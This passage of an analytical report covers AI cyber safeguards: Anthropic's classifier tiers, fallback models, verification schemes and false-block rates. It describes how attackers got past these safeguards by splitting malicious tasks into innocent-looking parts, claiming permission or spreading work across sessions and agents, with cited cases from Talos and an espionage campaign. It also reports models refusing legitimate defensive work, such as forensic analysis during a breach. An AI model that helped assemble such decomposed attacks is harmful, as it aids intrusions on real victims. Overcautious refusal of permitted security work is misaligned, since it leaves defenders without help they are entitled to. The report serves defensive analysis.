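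This result looks inconsistent with the grouping monitor's own tests, in which it caught 66% to 87% of attacks. The main difference is probably the harmless traffic. Those tests mixed attacks with general coding and web conversations, while the later study added thousands of honest requests for exactly the functions the attackers wanted. Real traffic presumably falls between the two, depending on the withheld capability. Attackers' requests may stand out a little if they lead to an exploit, but probably not if they lead to a faster training run.

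Sun and colleagues suggest looking for evidence beyond the requests, such as verified identities or payment details, or making new accounts expensive and limiting how fast they can send requests. These measures also burden honest new users, and a company can't apply them to parts that a user gets from a competitor.

### Dividing the work and putting it back together

The attack success rates in this research mostly come from tasks that the researchers already knew how to split. Sun and colleagues screened 491 programming tasks. A model produced a plan for dividing every one, but only 262 of the plans (53%) led to working pieces that fitted together, and all 91 tasks in the final test came from that group. The 97.6% success rate therefore measures how often attacks that were certain to work without the defences still worked against them, not how often splitting works.

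These tasks were also short, with two to six parts, and each part had an automatic test. Somebody who splits a longer job has to notice which answers are wrong. On DecompBench, most failures on split tasks came from mistakes rather than refusals. In one case, an agent misread a reply from an earlier part, and every later part used the wrong value. When GPT-5-mini made mistakes, the first one came in the last third of the parts 57% of the time.

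Experts divided the tasks in Isak and Dressman's study, but a model may be able to do this for a novice. In Brown and colleagues' 2026 attack, the supervisor was gpt-oss-120b, an open model. It solved none of a set of hard security puzzles with an ordinary agent set-up, but solved 37% to 40% of them when it directed GPT-5.2 agents that never saw the whole task. Splitting may therefore help novices more than the difficulty of doing it by hand would suggest. The puzzles were a favourable case, though, because the supervisor could use a program to check whether it had found the answer.

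Splitting a task may also make up for a model's poor planning. Qwen3-Coder-30B completed 30% of the MT-AgentRisk tasks when it received them whole and 51% when it received them in parts. Its refusals fell by 13 percentage points, so unless the difference is due to chance, at least 8 points of the 21-point gain must have another cause. The most likely cause is that splitting the task gave the model a plan. A developer that relies on a model being unable to chain many steps together is therefore vulnerable to users who have a better planner split the task.

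Exploits are harder to plan in advance because the right next step depends on the result of the last one. None of these researchers tried to obtain a browser exploit like those in ExploitBench, or improvements to a model's training code, through separate requests. A user could easily divide the training-code work, though, because engineers already divide it among themselves.

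## Restrictions and misuse observed in released products

Anyone who wants to divide up a prohibited task has to know which parts a model will help with. Anthropic publishes this information for cyber work on Fable 5 in four lists, ranging from tasks its classifiers should always block to tasks they should not block.

*Prohibited uses* include ransomware, smuggling out stolen data, and writing malicious software. Anthropic puts a task in this category if it helps attackers far more than defenders. *High-risk dual uses* include exploit development, *penetration testing* (breaking into a system with its owner's permission to test its security), and finding flaws that other widely available models can't easily find. Security professionals do this work every day, and Anthropic distinguishes it from crime by who does it and with whose permission. Anthropic can't confirm either from a request,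 so it blocks these tasks on Fable 5 as well.

*Low-risk dual uses*, such as finding flaws that other tools already find, tend to help defenders. Anthropic expects to allow many of these requests but blocks a large share because they fall within its safety margin. A block on *benign* work, such as debugging, is probably a mistake.

When a classifier flags a request to Fable 5, the older Opus 4.8 answers instead, and the user gets a notice of the switch. This makes sense if Opus 4.8 mostly lacks the capability Anthropic wants to withhold. Opus 4.8 is far worse at writing exploits, so an attacker loses access to most of that skill, while a customer with a legitimate request still gets a decent answer.

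The Hacker News reports that Anthropic designed the cyber classifier to block other steps of an attack, such as surveying a target and moving between machines on its network. This helps against someone who requests an attack one stage at a time, as long as each stage looks like part of an attack.

In July, Anthropic set a narrower restriction for Opus 5. The main change concerns *source code*, the text programmers write, as opposed to the compiled program that a computer runs and people can't easily read.

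| Task | Fable 5 | Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Debugging, secure coding, fixing known flaws | Allowed, with some mistaken blocks | Allowed, with fewer mistaken blocks |
| Finding flaws in source code | Blocked if other models can't easily find them, and often otherwise | Allowed |
| Finding flaws in compiled programs | Same as for source code | Blocked |
| Penetration testing and exploit development | Blocked | Blocked, except for some verified users |
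| Ransomware and other malicious software | Blocked | Blocked for everyone |

### Why Anthropic allows source-code analysis

Anthropic wanted professional programmers and hobbyists to be able to use Opus 5 to look for bugs in source code, which is a normal part of writing secure software. It considers searching compiled programs more typical of attackers, who often don't have the source code. The company that wrote a library's catalogue program can therefore give Opus 5 the source code and ask what is wrong with it, but an attacker who has only the compiled program can't use Opus 5 to search it for bugs. The same restriction applies to the library's own security officer, who also has only the compiled program. Anthropic acknowledges that some people have innocent reasons for searching compiled programs.

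More generally, Anthropic cites a long-held view in the security community that defenders gain more from a responsibly disclosed flaw than attackers do, because defenders learn what to fix. It accepts that attackers sometimes build exploits from public reports and patches, and says this is why it blocks the automatic generation of exploits. The restrictions on Opus 5 therefore allow one subskill, finding a flaw, and block another, turning the flaw into an exploit.

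Anthropic restricted Fable 5 to keep attackers away from flaws that no other available model could find. That reason fits poorly with its decision to let anyone scan source code with Opus 5, which is almost as good as Mythos 5 at finding flaws. Anthropic later gave everyone the same permission on Fable 5.1, an even stronger model, so weak ability can't be why it allowed source-code analysis. It seems to have decided that the benefit to defenders was worth the risk.

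Having a program's source code is also a poor sign of owning the program when the code is public. Anyone can download the projects in Anthropic's OSS-Fuzz test, for example. An attacker can ask Opus 5 for flaws in such a project and get the exploit elsewhere. The project's maintainers can use the model to look for flaws first, but they may not be able to fix them quickly. According to The Hacker News, some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down its reports because they couldn't write patches fast enough, and a serious flaw found by Mythos Preview took about two weeks to patch on average. Mythos Preview built working Linux exploits in under a day each when given only a published flaw and its patch. Allowing everyone to find flaws is therefore much safer while few people can get a model to write exploits.

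### What a wide line costs

Three widely circulated figures on how much these blocks affect users all come from Anthropic. For the first, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that Fable 5's safeguards trigger in less than 5% of sessions on average. The rate per request should be much lower, because one session can contain dozens of requests, so Mowshowitz's estimate of 5% of requests is probably too high. The under-5% figure includes correct blocks, as The Hacker News points out, so it isn't a rate of mistakes. It also covers other restricted subjects, such as biology.

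Even so, a block in 5% of sessions would interrupt a heavy user often. Someone who started ten sessions a day, each with a 5% chance of an interruption, would have about a 40% chance of at least one interruption every day. In practice, the blocks presumably fall mostly on people whose work resembles security research, and many other customers never encounter one.

The second figure is Anthropic's forecast, from its own testing before release, that the cyber classifiers on Opus 5 would intervene about 85% less often than those on Fable 5. Anthropic also reports that the Opus 5 classifiers catch nearly as many harmful requests. If both are right, harmful requests can't have made up much more than 15% of what Fable 5's cyber classifiers stopped. The rest would have been source-code scanning, which Anthropic now allows, and other work it had no strong wish to prevent. This calculation assumes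 that Anthropic's test examples resemble real misuse and that both estimates apply to similar traffic.

Anthropic also measured how often the safeguards block ordinary defensive work. It sampled security-related sessions from two earlier Opus models and used a language model to pick out those that were purely defensive, such as sessions spent fixing a known flaw or responding to a break-in. Opus 5's safeguards blocked significantly fewer of these than Fable 5's did.

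A cleaner measurement came in September with Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. The two have the same weights, so a difference in their scores should come from the safeguards. According to a footnote in Anthropic's results, which paddo (2026) points out in *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, cyber safeguards lowered Fable 5.1's score by 5.1 percentage points on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work. The blogger says the affected tasks had no cyber content. To lower the score that much, the safeguards must have interfered with at least 5% of attempts, and with more if the fallback model solved some of the tasks it took over. Anthropic had chosen a wider safety margin for Fable 5.1 because the model was better at cyber tasks.

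Fable 5.2 followed in November with the third figure, a 55% reduction. Le Goff's *Claude Fable 5.2 réduit les faux positifs de 55 %* reports that Anthropic observed about 55% fewer blocks of any kind than with Fable 5.1 in its first trials, although the headline describes this as a fall in false positives. The 85% and 55% figures can't be combined because they are measured against different models. Le Goff adds that an independent evaluator still saw Opus 4.8 take over a request for a plan to make an application more secure.

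Security researchers complain about restrictions on their work. Helton, in *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, describes being blocked in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. According to the error message, he could apply for an exemption and could switch to an older model if the refusals continued. Anthropic approved his application a few days later.

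A few days is a long time during an attack. Cisco Talos, the networking company's security research group, calls the problem a "safety penalty" on defenders. It gives the example of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. During a breach in July 2026, Hugging Face's main cloud model refused to analyse forensic data. Evidence from a break-in contains the attacker's commands and tools, so a victim's request for help can look much like an attacker's.

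Mowshowitz replies to such complaints that customers should compare Fable 5 with Opus, not with an unrestricted Mythos 5, which Anthropic would not have released to the public. Without Fable 5, they would have had Opus for every request instead of about one in twenty. That was a good answer in June, when customers who disliked the broad restrictions could stay with the best Opus model and lose nothing they had before. It became weaker in September, when Anthropic applied Fable 5.1's stricter safeguards to Opus 5.5 as well.

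### Access for verified users

Because a request can't prove who sent it, Anthropic checks some customers in advance. In July, Anthropic's *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude Opus and Sonnet* described a free scheme with a single level of access. Approved users could do high-risk dual-use work, such as exploiting flaws, but not prohibited work, such as writing ransomware. In August, Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* announced plans to expand the scheme. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* sets out the version that replaced it in October, which has three levels:

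| Level | Work it permits | Who can apply |
|---|---|---|
| Defense | Analysing malicious software, responding to attacks, checking whether a reported flaw is real | Organisations and individuals |
| Red Team | Exploit development, authorised penetration testing | Organisations, for up to 75 users |
| Specialized | Authorised attacks on critical systems, such as power grids and flight systems | Organisations, for up to 25 users |

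Individuals prove their identity with an official document and sometimes a live photograph. A security firm that wants Red Team access must provide evidence that is harder to fake, such as a recent public credit for discovering a flaw or a recognised accreditation. Smaller firms can instead offer several weaker pieces of evidence, including proof that two of their testers hold suitable certificates and a redacted example of past work. Anthropic and the US government jointly review applications for the highest level.

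The scheme therefore gives the withheld capability mainly to people who can show that they already have the skill. It speeds up their work, while a beginner who wants to learn exploit development stays blocked. Anthropic also considers who the work is ultimately for, and is more cautious with organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers. It also considers the risk that someone could force an approved organisation to hand over its access.

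Someone could bypass the checks with a stolen or shared account, so applicants must promise security measures such as replacing access keys at least every seven days. An approved firm needs separate permission to do security work for its clients, and those clients may not give the model instructions or read its raw output. Most approved users must also let Anthropic keep their data, which it needs for any stateful defence. Anthropic warns approved users to expect some mistaken blocks even after approval.

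OpenAI also uses vetting, and offers GPT-6 Cyber, from November 2026, to approved security users instead of the general public.

Vetting can distinguish between two people who send the same request for opposite reasons, which classifiers can't do. But it covers only the work that Anthropic blocks. Anyone can get help with debugging without being vetted, so an attacker who can build an exploit from that help has no reason to apply for vetting.

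### How the blocks hold up

The classifiers did well in tests that asked a model for clearly prohibited work. In Anthropic's test of Opus 5, an attacking AI model could make 400 calls to Opus 5, learned which ones the safeguards had blocked, and could go back and try a different approach. Anthropic reports a very low success rate, similar to Fable 5's. Trajectory Labs, an outside firm, spent about 100 hours attacking the Opus 5 safeguards and completed one task, using a method that Anthropic doesn't expect to work widely. Two other firms completed none.

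More than 1,000 hours of outside attempts to bypass Fable 5's safeguards produced no *universal jailbreak*, a method that removes all of them. But the UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one during brief testing, and Anthropic concedes that it probably can't prevent such jailbreaks entirely. It aims to make them slow and expensive enough to catch before anyone uses them widely.

In November 2025, Anthropic published *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*, about a group it believed was sponsored by the Chinese state. The group used Claude Code to attack roughly thirty organisations and broke into a few of them. It gave Claude small tasks that each looked innocent and presented the work as legitimate security testing. Anthropic estimated that AI did 80% to 90% of the work and that people made perhaps four to six important decisions per intrusion.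 Claude also made things up at times, including login details, so people had to check its results.

In this campaign, a real attacker used task decomposition successfully against real targets. It also shows how little of the work people have to do themselves. But the campaign predates the classifiers on Anthropic's 2026 models, so it isn't evidence that the same approach would work against Opus 5.

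Cisco Talos found more cases in logs of AI conversations left on attackers' computers. Infosecurity Magazine's *Cybercriminals Bypass AI Safety Controls by Splitting Malicious Tasks Across Multiple Sessions* dates Talos's report to 4 August 2026. The attackers mostly claimed to have permission or split the work across sessions and files. Talos saw no sophisticated tricks and concluded that guardrails gave little protection, whichever company's model the attackers used.

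The most organised example was Hephaestus, a set of tools that divided each attack among more than a dozen AI agents, none of which was given the overall goal. Talos found that the operators had broken into several organisations, mainly in Southeast Asia, and saw little or no sign that a model had objected.

### Skill as a limit

Talos also concluded that what attackers achieved with AI depended largely on their own skill. One person with little understanding of programming had a model build a tool for flooding websites with traffic. The model began to refuse once the purpose became obvious, but it had already supplied a basic version. The attacker, who seemed to control nearly 2,000 Android televisions, then had trouble repairing and extending the tool because the model kept refusing. The late refusals still did some good because this user lacked the skill to continue alone.

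Skill in another field could partly make up for weak programming. One man who understood bulk email very well, but not software, had AI build and run a system for testing tens of millions of addresses. He often told it only what result he wanted. The system worked badly in places, and the AI spent much of its time repairing faults it had introduced. He still got much further than he could have without AI, because he could tell when results looked wrong.

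A third attacker used AI to turn a published method of attacking React2Shell, a flaw in widely used web software, into a pipeline that searched for vulnerable servers and collected passwords and other secrets. The files contained material from 54 targets. Talos judged this person a novice or intermediate programmer and found no sign of original vulnerability research. Much of what AI added was the engineering needed to run a known attack on a large scale, which is difficult to withhold because customers use the same engineering to build ordinary data pipelines.

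Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) spent a year investigating misuse of Anthropic's models. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, they question the assumption that technical sophistication is a good measure of how much risk an attacker poses. This complicates the earlier conclusion about skill but doesn't necessarily contradict it, because a skilled attacker may still achieve more with AI than an unskilled one, even if AI now makes some unskilled attackers dangerous enough to matter.

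### Attempts that nobody counted

These investigations establish that people do combine permitted help into attacks, but they don't show how often this happens or how many attempts the restrictions stopped. Suppose investigators had published twenty cases in which splitting a task worked. The restrictions would have stopped 20% of attempts if 25 people had tried it, but 99% if 2,000 had.

Talos's collection may also be unrepresentative. It contains people careless enough to leave their logs where researchers could find them, and someone who gave up after one refusal would leave little to study. Even in this collection, one model refused to test a company's systems without proof of permission, and another resisted requests from an attacker who wanted to break into apps on the messaging service Telegram. That attacker switched to a model without restrictions and succeeded. The developer of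 the model that resisted could have counted this as a blocked attack, since it had no way of knowing that the attacker had succeeded elsewhere.

Sometimes even a full record of a conversation isn't enough to recognise misuse. Talos had access to long conversations in which people searched for security flaws, and in several cases it couldn't determine whether they had permission. A classifier that reads the same conversations as they happen has no better evidence.

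The other recurring example, improving a model's training code, would be even harder to investigate, because speeding up a training run isn't a crime and usually has no victim who would call in a security firm.

### Crime that needs no prohibited skill

Many criminals get real use out of Claude without jailbreaking it or splitting up a prohibited task, because most of their work isn't prohibited. Ben Collier, a senior lecturer at the University of Edinburgh, presented a study of cybercrime forums from the release of ChatGPT in 2022 to the end of 2025. Computer Weekly's *Cyber experts take an optimistic view of AI-powered hacking* quotes his conclusion that "most of the coding involved in cyber crime isn't hacking". Most of it is the administration and basic engineering that any small startup needs.

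A restriction on exploit development therefore leaves most of this help in place. It was never meant to stop a criminal from building a website or a customer database. But a developer that measured success by the total amount of cybercrime might see little change even if the restriction worked perfectly.

Collier also found that most forum members lacked the basic technical skills to use AI tools effectively for crime, and that the "dark AI" products advertised to them had made little impact.

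Otto (2026), a reporter at the security news site CyberScoop who had no coding experience, describes in *I’ve never hunted for a software vulnerability before* how he found a real flaw in six hours with two free AI models. One of the models, Gemini Flash 3.8, helped him choose a promising kind of target, and he settled on WPIDE, an add-on for editing files on WordPress websites. He then followed instructions about what to look for in its code, at first without understanding the terms. The flaw could let an attacker trick a logged-in administrator's browser into making unwanted changes. More than 40,000 sites had installed the add-on, and an outside organisation confirmed the flaw within a day of his report.

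Otto's success doesn't contradict Collier's study, which ended almost a year earlier, when models were weaker. Otto also knew the security industry from his job, which may have helped him pick a target and recognise a useful result. A single success also doesn't show how many beginners try the same thing and find nothing.

It does show that beginners can now sometimes find flaws in source code, a subskill that Anthropic began permitting with Opus 5. Turning a memory flaw in a browser into an attack still takes a long and difficult step. Attacks on websites often need no such step, so a block on writing exploits may not delay someone for long once they have found a flaw like Otto's.
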